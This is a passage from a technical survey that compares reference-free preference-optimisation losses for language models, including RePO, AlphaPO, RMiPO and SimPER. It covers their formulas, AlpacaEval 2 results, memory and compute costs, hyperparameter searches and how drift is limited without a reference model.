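SimPER drops both of SimPO's constants. Some other losses drop only beta, while others keep both constants and use the training data to adjust one of them. AlphaPO adds a constant, but its formula includes SimPO and a close relative of SimPER as special cases, so its experiments are relevant to both.

### RePO: a cutoff instead of the logistic function

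Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, keep SimPO's average log-probabilities but replace the logistic function with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePO}}=\max\big(0,\;\gamma-(a_w-a_l)\big)$$

Gamma is now the required gap between the two averages, so it corresponds to gamma divided by beta in SimPO. It is the only constant left, and Wu and colleagues search for its value between 0 and 1. In the example pair, with averages of -1.0 and -1.2, a gamma of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.3. The pair's gradient weight stays at 1 until the gap reaches 0.5, then drops to zero.

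Wu and colleagues describe the RePO loss as SimPO without beta, or SLiC-HF without its SFT term. It is even closer to RRHF, because with gamma at zero it is RRHF's ranking term alone.

They also show that RePO is what SimPO becomes as beta grows without limit. In RePO's notation, SimPO's loss divided by beta is

$$\frac1\beta\log\Big(1+e^{\beta(\gamma-(a_w-a_l))}\Big)$$

For the example pair, this equals 0.52 with beta at 2, 0.305 with beta at 10 and 0.3 as beta goes to infinity. The limit is the RePO loss, so RePO has no beta to tune. Dividing by beta is necessary because SimPO's gradient contains beta as a factor and, on pairs below the margin, grows without limit as beta increases. The printed proof leaves the factor in and relies on the Adam optimiser to cancel it.

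The next table shows what this does to the weight of a pair, leaving out the common factor of beta, when gamma in RePO's notation is 0.3:

| Gap between averages | SimPO, beta 2 | SimPO, beta 10 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 (wrong order) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 (right order, below margin) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.6 (above margin) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |

RePO ignores pairs above the margin and gives all the others equal weight, however badly the policy ranks them. With a gamma of 0.4 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 48 per cent of pairs were above the margin after 200 training steps and 58 per cent after 400. Training made a single pass through the data, so a pair that was already above the margin when training reached it had no effect.

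When Wu and colleagues raised SimPO's beta from 1 to 10 with the margin fixed, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then levelled off near RePO's. This is the best evidence that beta is dispensable, at least on the two models they tested, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The main comparison also includes Mistral. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Model | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|
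| Mistral-Instruct, 7B | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct, 9B | 72.4 | 73.6 |

RePO led in all four settings, but its leads on Mistral and Gemma 2 are too small to mean much. Adding the cutoff to ordinary DPO, which uses a reference model, gave similar gains, from 48.2 to 50.3 per cent on Llama 3 with the stronger labels and from 70.4 to 73.8 on Gemma 2. The cutoff therefore helps with or without a reference model. Zhao and colleagues had kept the logistic function in RainbowPO because it did better than a squared loss, but they compared only those two functions.

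Wu and colleagues describe performance as highly sensitive to the remaining constant, gamma, with a peak at intermediate values. They also report that a fixed gamma of 0.5 roughly matches SimPO on three models. Lowering gamma from 1.0 to 0.2 during training did better than any fixed value they plotted it against, but this schedule has two constants instead of one. A variant called RePO++ restores SimPO's graded weights below the margin, which also brings back beta. It scored 1.6 points lower than RePO on Llama 3 and 0.5 points higher on Gemma 2.

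The theoretical argument for RePO is that a ReLU is the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 for a correctly ranked one. The envelope is the highest convex function that never exceeds that loss. Wu and colleagues infer that RePO resists poor local minima. However, RePO's loss is convex only in the gap between the averages, not in the billions of parameters that training changes. In addition, when gamma is positive, the ReLU is the envelope of a different 0-1 loss, which also counts a correctly ranked pair as an error if its gap is below gamma.

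### AlphaPO and its link to inverse perplexity

SimPO, RePO and SimPER turn a response's probability into a reward in different ways. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, make the shape of this reward adjustable. With $p$ for the inverse perplexity, their reward is

$$r_\alpha(x,y)=\frac{\beta\,\big(1-p^{-\alpha}\big)}{\alpha}$$

The rest of the loss is the same as in SimPO, with a logistic function and a margin gamma. AlphaPO needs no reference model, but it has three constants to tune. The formula comes from earlier work that replaced the KL divergence behind DPO with a family of other divergences. That work kept the reference model and did not normalise by length, and in its experiments no value of alpha did better than zero, which gives standard DPO.

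Three values of alpha give familiar rewards. Since $p=e^{a}$, where $a$ is the average log-probability, $p^{-\alpha}$ is $e^{-\alpha a}$. For alpha close to zero this is about $1-\alpha a$, so the reward becomes $\beta a$, which is SimPO's. At an alpha of 1 the reward is $\beta(1-1/p)$, a linear function of perplexity. At -1 it is

$$r_{-1}(x,y)=\beta\,(p-1)$$

which is linear in inverse perplexity, the quantity that SimPER trains on. Gupta and colleagues give all three forms. The derivation that follows, which connects the last one to SimPER's loss, is not from their paper.

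When one reward is subtracted from the other, the constant -1 cancels. The AlphaPO loss for a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(p_w-p_l)-\gamma\big)=\log\Big(1+e^{\gamma+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}}\Big)$$

because SimPER's loss is $p_l-p_w$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{AlphaPO}}=\beta\,\sigma\big(\gamma+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}\big)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}$$

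Within a pair, AlphaPO with alpha at -1 therefore balances the chosen and rejected responses exactly as SimPER does. The only difference is that it gives some pairs more weight than others. SimPER's loss lies between -1 and 1, so with gamma at zero the largest possible weight is $e^\beta$ times the smallest. That ratio is 1.1 for a beta of 0.1, 12 for a beta of 2.5 and about 22,000 for a beta of 10. As beta approaches zero, all pairs get the same weight and the gradient becomes SimPER's, apart from a constant factor. SimPER thus removes beta by taking it to zero, whereas RePO removes it by taking it to infinity.

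Alpha also controls the balance within a pair. The push on a response's average log-probability is proportional to $p^{-\alpha}$. The table shows the push on the rejected response divided by the push on the chosen one:

| Alpha | Averages -1.0 and -1.2 | Rejected unlikely (-1.0 and -4.0) | Chosen unlikely (-4.0 and -1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 16.4 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 0.50 |
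| 1 | 1.22 | 20.1 | 0.06 |

When the policy ranks the pair wrongly, a positive alpha makes the update mostly raise the chosen response, which is where SimPER's gradient is weakest. In the middle column, it pushes the rejected response down harder, but this has little effect because the logistic function gives the pair almost no weight. With beta at 2 and alpha at 0.25, the reward gap in that column is 11.5, compared with 6 for SimPO.

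In the experiments, a slightly positive alpha gave the best win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Performance fell on both sides of the peak, more steeply on the negative side. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of chosen responses along with rejected ones, and which they consider milder for positive alpha. But their analysis shows that a higher alpha makes the chosen response more likely to gain probability only when the pair is wrongly ranked, while a lower alpha does so when it is correctly ranked. In their training runs with alpha between -2 and 2, the probabilities moved most when alpha was near zero.

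The steep fall for negative alpha counts against a reward based on inverse perplexity. These runs put inverse perplexity through a logistic function and vary the exponent, which is close to two experiments missing from SimPER's ablations. But beta and gamma have a different effect when alpha is negative. At an alpha of -1, the reward gap for the example pair is 0.067 times beta, a third of SimPO's 0.2. With beta at 2 and gamma at 1, a chosen response with an inverse perplexity below 0.5 can never meet the margin, even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero. Gupta and colleagues held the other hyperparameters fixed when they studied how alpha affects the probabilities. If they did the same for the win rates, negative values were at a disadvantage that SimPER avoids because it has neither beta nor gamma.

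With alpha tuned for each model, AlphaPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.4 per cent on Llama-3-Instruct, compared with 42.1 for SimPO. With preference labels from a stronger reward model, AlphaPO scored 53.0 and SimPO 51.7. On Gemma 2 the difference was only 0.4 points, and AlphaPO did slightly worse than both SimPO and DPO on Arena-Hard. These gains are modest given that AlphaPO has a third constant to tune, and some of them may come from the extra tuning.

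The paper's appendix also describes a version of AlphaPO with a reference model. At an alpha of -1, this version's rewards contain the same ratios that result from adding a reference model to SimPER in the most direct way.

### Setting the margin from mutual information

In the losses so far, every pair has the same margin. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, published in April 2026, introduces RMiPO, which keeps SimPO's loss but computes a separate gamma for each pair. It does this from pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much the prompt raises the probability of a response:

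$$\mathrm{PMI}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The second term is the log-probability of the response without the prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is fairly likely after any prompt, so its PMI is low even when its probability is high. The policy supplies both terms, so RMiPO needs no reference model. If $\Delta$ is the PMI of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the margin is

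$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l)=0.3+1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

The margin is 1.6 when the rejected response has the higher PMI, and it falls towards 0.3 as the chosen response's PMI rises above that of the rejected response. Pairs that the policy already separates clearly therefore stop contributing sooner.

The formula adjusts the margin less finely than it appears to, because RMiPO computes PMI over the whole response without dividing by length. The margin falls to 0.78 at a PMI difference of 1 and to 0.31 at a difference of 5. Suppose the prompt raises the log-probability of every token by 0.3 on average. A 100-token response then has a PMI of 30, and a 50-token response has a PMI of 15. The margin is 0.3 if the longer response is chosen and 1.6 if it is rejected, so length alone determines which extreme applies, even though the rest of the loss normalises for length.

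RMiPO adapts gamma but fixes beta at 2. The paper argues that beta only rescales the gradient and does not change where training settles, though it acknowledges that the method depends on a reasonable beta. But beta also changes the relative weights of the pairs, and Wu and colleagues found that it affected SimPO's win rate.

The loss therefore has three constants, which the researchers kept the same in all their settings. The limits of 0.3 and 1.6 are also the lowest and highest gammas that Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO on Mistral, one of the two model families in the RMiPO experiments. Developers can use RMiPO on these models without a new hyperparameter search, but the results don't show that the same limits would work for other models.

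### Adaptive losses that keep the reference model

Alpha-DPO, despite the similar name, is unrelated to AlphaPO's reward. It starts from SimPO's loss and uses the reference model to vary the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha\text{-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\big[\gamma+\alpha M^*\big]\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for the two responses, and $M^*$ is that gap standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bracket is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. With gamma at 0.3 and alpha at 0.1, a pair with an average gap has a margin of 0.3, and a pair one standard deviation above the mean has a margin of 0.4. With alpha at 0, the loss is SimPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* calls the loss equivalent to DPO when alpha is 1, but the formula does not support this, because the part that training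 can change is still SimPO's length-normalised gap.

In alpha-DPO, the margin grows for pairs on which the policy has improved most over the reference model, so these pairs contribute to training for longer. RMiPO does roughly the opposite, using smaller margins for pairs that the policy already separates well. Alpha-DPO's rule may help with mislabelled pairs, which are hard for the policy to learn, because it gives them smaller margins.

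Two further methods keep DPO's loss and adjust beta. Beta-DPO raises beta for pairs with a larger implicit reward gap $M_i$, using

$$\beta_i=\big[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

where $M_0$ is a baseline for the gap, and it filters out unusual pairs. Epsilon-DPO chooses for each pair between beta and two nearby values, $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\beta(1+\varepsilon)$, according to how the policy's preference for the chosen response changes when beta does. Both methods replace one constant with two or more, in the hope that the new ones need less tuning.

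ORPO has an adaptive scale too, without a reference model or an added constant. Zhao and colleagues show that, when the two averages are close, its log odds ratio is approximately

$$\frac{a_w-a_l}{1-p_l}$$

This is SimPO's reward gap without the margin and with $1/(1-p_l)$ in place of beta. That factor falls towards 1 as the rejected response becomes less likely, so it is usually smaller than SimPO's beta.

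The RMiPO paper compares most of these methods on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent:

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| Alpha-DPO | 21.0 | 32.3 | 24.6 | 46.6 |
| Beta-DPO | 15.7 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| Epsilon-DPO | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
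| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

RMiPO and SimPER are never more than 0.6 points apart, which is too small a difference to rank them. RMiPO's elaborate margin therefore gave no measurable improvement over SimPER, which has no margin. Epsilon-DPO has the highest score on Llama-3-Base, so a loss can keep the reference model and still perform well.

RMiPO's leads over SimPO are harder to interpret. Both Mistral scores for SimPO, and the one for Llama-3-Base, are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024. The RMiPO paper describes extensive tuning of every baseline, but these scores look reused. If they were, differences in software or training set-up could explain part of the gap.

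### The losses side by side

In the table below, "above only" means that a response's reward has an upper limit but can fall indefinitely as the response becomes less likely.

| Loss | Reference model | Loss hyperparameters | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | beta | above only |
| Beta-DPO | yes | initial beta, alpha, filter strength | above only |
| Epsilon-DPO | yes | beta, epsilon | above only |
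| Alpha-DPO | yes | alpha, beta, gamma | above only |
| RRHF | no | none | above only |
| SLiC-HF | no | delta, lambda | above only |
| CPO | no | beta, SFT weight fixed at 1 | above only |
| ORPO | no | lambda | no |
| SimPO | no | beta, gamma | above only |
| RePO | no | gamma | above only |
| AlphaPO | no | alpha, beta, gamma | yes if alpha is negative, otherwise above only |
| RMiPO | no | beta and two limits for gamma, all fixed | above only |
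| SimPER | no | none | yes, between 0 and 1 |

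## Memory, compute and tuning cost

Dropping the reference model reduces the memory and compute each training run needs, but the saving is modest and DPO can match part of it. Dropping loss hyperparameters reduces the number of runs a developer needs to find good settings. This may save more, depending on how widely the developer would otherwise have searched.

### Computation in one run

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model computes probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. For each weight matrix, the forward pass does one matrix multiplication. The backward pass does two, one for the gradient of the weights and one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer. If a forward pass on a preference pair takes 1 unit of computation, the backward pass takes about 2. A reference-free loss needs about 3 units per pair. DPO needs about 4, because it also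 runs a forward pass through the reference model, so removing the reference model cuts computation by about 25 per cent.

Developers often save memory by recomputing activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, instead of storing them. This adds a second forward pass for the policy but not for the reference model, which has no backward pass. The total becomes 4 units without the reference model and 5 with it, so the saving from removing it falls to 20 per cent. Recomputation is on by default for DPO in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, according to the manual page *DPO Trainer*.

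Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took roughly 20 per cent less time than a standard implementation of DPO when training Llama-3-Base on eight H100 GPUs. This is close to the estimate, but partly by luck, because the estimate leaves out the optimiser's updates and communication between GPUs. SimPER needs the same passes as SimPO, and exponentiating two averages takes almost no compute, so its runs should take the same time. ORPO can also remove the need for a separate SFT stage.

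Creating the preference data can reduce the percentage saved, because it takes the same compute whichever loss is used. In the Instruct setup, the starting model writes five responses to each prompt, which takes at least 2.5 units for every pair used in training. With those 2.5 units included, a single run takes 6.5 units with DPO and 5.5 without a reference model, a saving of 15 per cent.

### Memory for a second model

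It may seem that removing one of two equally large models would halve the memory, but the policy needs far more memory per parameter than the frozen reference model. The table shows a typical run for a model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the Adam optimiser, with everything split evenly across eight GPUs:

| | Bytes per parameter | Total | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 2 GB |
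| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 2 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB | 4 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB | 8 GB |
| Policy, all of the above | 16 | 128 GB | 16 GB |
| Reference weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 2 GB |

Leaving out the reference model reduces this part of the memory from 18 to 16 GB per GPU, or by 11 per cent. Activations also take memory, so the percentage saved overall is smaller. For two sequences of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length Meng and colleagues used, storing every activation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes on the order of 20 GB. Recomputing activations reduces this to about 1 GB, plus some working memory. The model's scores for every token in its vocabulary of about 128,000 take another 2.1 GB in 32-bit precision.

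Meng and colleagues measured a drop of about 10 per cent in peak memory per GPU, which is probably more than the reference weights alone can explain. Those weights take 2 GB, which would be 10 per cent of a 20 GB peak. But the weights, gradients and optimiser state already take 18 GB before any activations, so the peak is probably higher than that. If it were 60 GB, the drop would be 6 GB. The rest of the drop likely comes from temporary results in the reference model's forward pass. Its vocabulary scores take another 2.1 GB per pair, and a GPU may process several pairs at once.

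The memory saved per GPU grows when fewer GPUs share the weights. On the four A100s that Xiao and colleagues used for SimPER, each GPU would hold 32 GB for the policy and 4 GB for a reference model. A reference model loaded in 32-bit precision takes 32 GB in total, twice the figure in the table. TRL uses this precision if the developer gives a model's name without choosing a format.

### Computing the reference values once

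Because the reference model is frozen, a developer can compute its log-probabilities before training, store two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory. For 60,000 pairs, the numbers take about half a megabyte.

Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if it ran the reference model's forward passes separately from training. They compared SimPO with the ordinary DPO implementation because separating the passes was not standard practice. TRL now has an option to compute the reference values in advance, but it is off by default.

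Whether this also saves time depends on how often the developer reuses the stored values. The table gives the cost per pair in forward-pass units, without recomputing activations:

| | One pass through the data | Three passes | Twelve runs of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free loss | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| DPO, reference model runs every time | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| DPO, stored reference values | 4 | 10 | 37 |

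In a single run with one pass through the data, computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance doesn't reduce the number of forward passes. It may still be somewhat faster, because TRL can use a larger batch for the reference model than for training. Over three passes, which is TRL's default, it reduces DPO's extra compute relative to a reference-free loss from 33 per cent to 11 per cent. Twelve tuning runs on the same data can share the stored values, which don't depend on beta or the learning rate, so the difference falls to less than 3 per cent.

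TRL's option doesn't work with streaming datasets, with a variant of DPO that regularly moves the reference model towards the policy, or with Liger Kernel, a collection of optimised GPU routines. According to Hugging Face, Liger Kernel cuts memory use by 60 per cent and raises throughput by 20 per cent. If those figures hold for a developer's set-up, it saves much more memory than removing the reference model would. To get both savings, a developer needs a different implementation or a loss without a reference model.

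### Turning the policy back into the reference model

Many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, called adapters. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so DPO can use the same frozen weights for both the policy and the reference model.

Switching off the adapter to recover the reference model works directly when the frozen weights already include supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the SFT stage also used an adapter, switching off all adapters would return the model from before SFT, which is the wrong reference. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how to avoid this by merging the SFT adapter into the model and training a new adapter on top. If the developer supplies no reference model, the DPO trainer then switches off the new adapter to obtain the reference values. Loading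 two copies of the model also works, but Hugging Face calls it very inefficient.

With adapters, the reference model takes almost no extra memory, but DPO still has to run its forward pass. A reference-free loss may save a larger share of training time with adapters than without them. Since the original weights are frozen, the backward pass can skip their gradients and takes about 1 unit of time instead of 2. A training step then takes about 2 units with a reference-free loss and about 3 with DPO, so removing the reference model saves a third. With recomputation, it saves a quarter. Storing the reference values also shortens DPO training here.

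The CPO experiments on translation also trained only added parameters, so DPO could have used the frozen model as its reference without a second copy. CPO's memory advantage in that setting therefore depends on whether the DPO implementation loads a second copy anyway.

### What the training libraries support

TRL's DPO trainer has more than a dozen losses, but SimPER is not one of them. One option, "sigmoid_norm", is attributed to the SimPO paper, but it is length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model. Its beta also defaults to 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues used values between 2 and 10 with averaged log-probabilities. A developer who selects this option expecting SimPO would get neither SimPO's memory saving nor a suitable default beta.

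TRL implements SimPO and AlphaPO in its CPO trainer and ORPO in a separate trainer. As of August 2026, it marks both trainers as experimental, but not its DPO trainer. PyTorch's torchtune library has a version of SimPO based on TRL's code, `torchtune.rlhf.loss.SimPOLoss`, and Swift's RLHF guide lists ORPO, CPO and SimPO among its methods.

Xiao and colleagues have released code for SimPER. TRL users can also add the loss by replacing one function in the DPO trainer, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does with a hinge loss. That example runs the reference model without computing gradients, a step SimPER doesn't need. Omitting it saves the reference model's forward pass, but the trainer may still load the model by default, so the developer has to prevent that to save memory.

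### Counting the tuning runs

Meng and colleagues published the values they searched for each loss, and Xiao and colleagues followed the same strategy for SimPER. Every loss had the same four learning rates, from 0.0000003 to 0.000001. Multiplying these by the values of the loss hyperparameters gives the size of each search. The last column shows the cost per pair of running every combination once, in the same units as before:

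| Loss | Loss hyperparameter values | Combinations with four learning rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | none | 4 | 12 |
| CPO | 3 betas | 12 | 36 |
| DPO | 3 betas | 12 | 48 |
| RRHF, with an adjustable SFT weight | 4 weights | 16 | 48 |
| ORPO | 4 lambdas | 16 | 48 |
| SimPO | 2 betas × 6 gammas | 48 | 144 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 deltas × 4 lambdas | 64 | 192 |

A full SimPO search would take three times as much compute as a full DPO search, even though each SimPO run takes less. The two searches would take the same compute if SimPO's covered only 16 hyperparameter combinations. SimPER would need a twelfth as many runs as SimPO and a third as many as DPO. Each trained model also needs evaluating, which adds the cost of a judge model when the benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.

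These are upper limits, because neither paper states that the researchers ran every combination, and a developer could tune one setting at a time. SimPO would then need four runs to choose a learning rate, one more to try the other beta and five more for the remaining gammas, or 10 in total. DPO would need 6 and SimPER 4. Tuning SimPO this way could miss good combinations because beta and gamma interact. Changing beta alone also changes the gap in average log-probability that SimPO requires.

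Experience with similar models can shorten the search further. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 and a gamma between 0.5 and 1.5, but in two of their four original settings they chose gammas just outside that range, 0.3 and 1.6. They later used a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3 for Llama-3-Instruct with the stronger labels. Both values were far outside the original search, so the 48 combinations would have missed SimPO's best published setting for that model. Wu and colleagues' results with higher betas also suggest that the betas in the first search were too low.

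Xiao and colleagues argue for fewer hyperparameters using a plot of SimPO's MT-Bench scores, which vary with gamma and peak at different gamma values for different models. This is weak evidence that SimPO is sensitive to gamma, because MT-Bench separates methods poorly, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. More convincing evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who found that SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate changed when they varied gamma.

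The number of constants in a loss is also a poor guide to tuning effort, because a constant with a reliable default adds little work. Xiao and colleagues count three constants for KTO, a loss that learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, and one for DPO. But two of KTO's constants stayed at 1 in these experiments, so the searches for KTO and DPO each had 12 combinations.

### What "hyperparameter-free" covers

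The phrase "without hyperparameters" in the SimPER paper's title applies only to the loss. The developer still has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and the number of passes through the data. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues list the learning rate as the one setting they searched for SimPER.

Meng and colleagues report that the learning rate strongly affects benchmark scores and that the best value differs between losses. For SimPO, they searched four learning rates and chose a different one for each of the four original settings. The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets during training. Training with adapters requires higher values, and Hugging Face suggests about 0.00001, ten times its default for training the whole model.

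SimPER's search needed only four runs, partly because earlier work had settled the other training hyperparameters. Meng and colleagues had tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one, two or three passes through the data, and found that a batch size of 128 and a single pass generally worked best. Xiao and colleagues adopted both settings for SimPER, along with the same sequence length limit and learning-rate schedule, and used mostly the same models and data. A developer with a different dataset may have to revisit these choices. Testing all nine combinations of batch size and number of passes would raise SimPER's search from 4 runs to 36 and SimPO's from 48 to 432.

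The number of passes can also change which loss needs less compute to reach a given quality. In the *RainbowPO* experiments, DPO gained much more than SimPO from two extra passes and further tuning. Three passes of DPO take 12 units of compute per pair and one pass of SimPO takes 3, a much larger difference than the 25 per cent saved by removing the reference model.

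## What limits drift when there is no reference model

DPO's reference model is meant to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. SimPO and SimPER leave the reference model out of the loss, so something else has to limit the drift. How much they lose by omitting it depends on what goes wrong in preference training and whether DPO's reference model prevents it.

### How the loss can improve while the text gets worse

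Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, each one token long. The dataset contains one pair, in which A is chosen and B is rejected. Response C does not appear in the data. The table compares two policies that training might produce, with beta at 0.1 for DPO, and beta at 2 and gamma at 1 for SimPO:

| | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
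| Probability of B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C (not in the data) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SimPO loss | 1.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SimPER loss | 0 | -0.64 | -0.08 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.29 | 1.18 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so DPO and SimPO give them the same loss. But the second policy produces C 90 per cent of the time, and nothing in the data shows whether C is a good answer or gibberish. The chosen response is now much less likely than before training, even though the loss has fallen.

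DPO's reference model doesn't stop the chosen and rejected responses from losing probability by the same factor, because it enters the loss only through the ratio of each response's probability to its reference probability, and the shared factor cancels. The explicit KL penalty in RLHF would discourage this shift, because it also covers the other responses that gain the probability. SimPER's loss and an SFT term on the chosen response discourage it too, though SimPER's loss does so only for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

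If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, it would end up near the starting policy, because training would raise the scores of chosen responses, lower those of rejected ones and leave all others unchanged. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters. Lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers that of a chosen response with similar wording, and the probability they lose goes to other text. With SimPO, a larger gamma further lowers the average log-probability of chosen responses. This average also fell under SimPER, though its training curves showed the smallest drop.

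A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless, because the chosen responses are fixed texts, often from other models, and the probability may move to better answers. RRHF's results on plain LLaMA show a harmful case, in which the reward rose while the perplexity of the output tripled. Meng and colleagues saw no such collapse with well-tuned SimPO, but they acknowledge that without regularisation the policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

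### Coverage and chi-squared regularisation

Theoretical work on offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, describes this problem in terms of coverage. The data cover a policy well if they contain comparisons of the kinds of responses that the policy produces. In the example, the data cover the first policy fairly well and the second badly. More pairs of A and B would not help, but a few comparisons between A and C would. Since no dataset can cover every possible response, an offline method needs a way to keep the policy near the responses that the data cover.

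A KL penalty limits drift only weakly. Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad response once in 100,000 answers, and a mislabelled pair makes its reward look 1 point higher than that of the other answers. With beta at 0.1, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward multiplies the response's probability relative to the other answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The policy then writes the bad response about 18 per cent of the time. Because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, even a very large ratio adds little to the penalty.

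The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. With $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\rho]\qquad\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho]-1$$

Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the RLHF penalty, and solving for the reward as in DPO, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(\log\rho+\rho)+\text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The prompt term cancels within a pair, as in DPO, so the new loss is the DPO loss with $\log\rho$ replaced by $\log\rho+\rho$. A reward advantage of 1 for the mislabelled response now allows a ratio of about 9 instead of 22,000, and the policy generates that response less than once in 10,000 answers.

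Chi-squared preference optimisation is based on this idea. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes it as a way to build in pessimism about uncertain responses. It has a guarantee against overoptimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. The guarantee depends on single-policy concentrability, a measure of how well the data cover the responses that one good policy would produce, so the data need not cover the responses of every policy.

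It is less clear how well this works in practice. The extra term in the reward restrains large increases in probability, but when a response becomes less likely, $\rho$ is close to zero and the reward is almost the same as DPO's. The loss also still contains only the responses in the dataset. The loss limits the probability of response C only if the implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every possible response, which training on pairs cannot enforce.

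The chi-squared penalty is also hard to use with long responses. Raising the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.1 multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 22,000. With beta at 0.1, DPO's implicit reward would be 1, while the chi-squared version would be about 2,200. A penalty this steep would block ordinary learning unless the developer made beta much smaller or clipped the reward. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the method's published results.

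The theory therefore gives a reason to regularise offline training, but it does not show that DPO's reference model provides enough regularisation. According to Çağatan and Akgün, earlier studies found that DPO also overoptimises, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. IPO, a DPO variant designed to prevent this, degraded similarly.

### Small learning rates and varied data

Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO does not need a KL penalty in practice. They give three reasons: the learning rate is small, the preference data cover many domains and tasks, and large language models can learn from new data without forgetting much of what they already know.

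The learning rate limits drift indirectly. With the Adam optimiser, one update changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. A single pass through 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 updates, so each weight can move by at most roughly 470 times the learning rate, whatever the loss. But this limit applies equally to useful and harmful changes, while a KL penalty on generated text depends on how much the model's output changes.

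Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the reference model on held-out chosen responses and found it reasonably small for SimPO. Raising beta lowered the divergence, more in DPO than in SimPO. On Mistral-Base, a smaller beta gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the higher divergence. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile.

The measurement has two limitations. It uses existing responses, so it could miss changes in text the policy itself generates. It also comes from Mistral-Base, for which Meng and colleagues chose the lowest learning rate in their search, $3\times10^{-7}$. Their best Llama-3-Instruct model used $10^{-6}$, more than three times as high.

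After they released that model, users reported that it had become worse at arithmetic and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues then trained it again at lower learning rates, and ran a similar test on Gemma 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, all in per cent. The models answered the GSM8K and MMLU questions without worked examples in the prompt:

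| Model and learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| SimPO, $6\times10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
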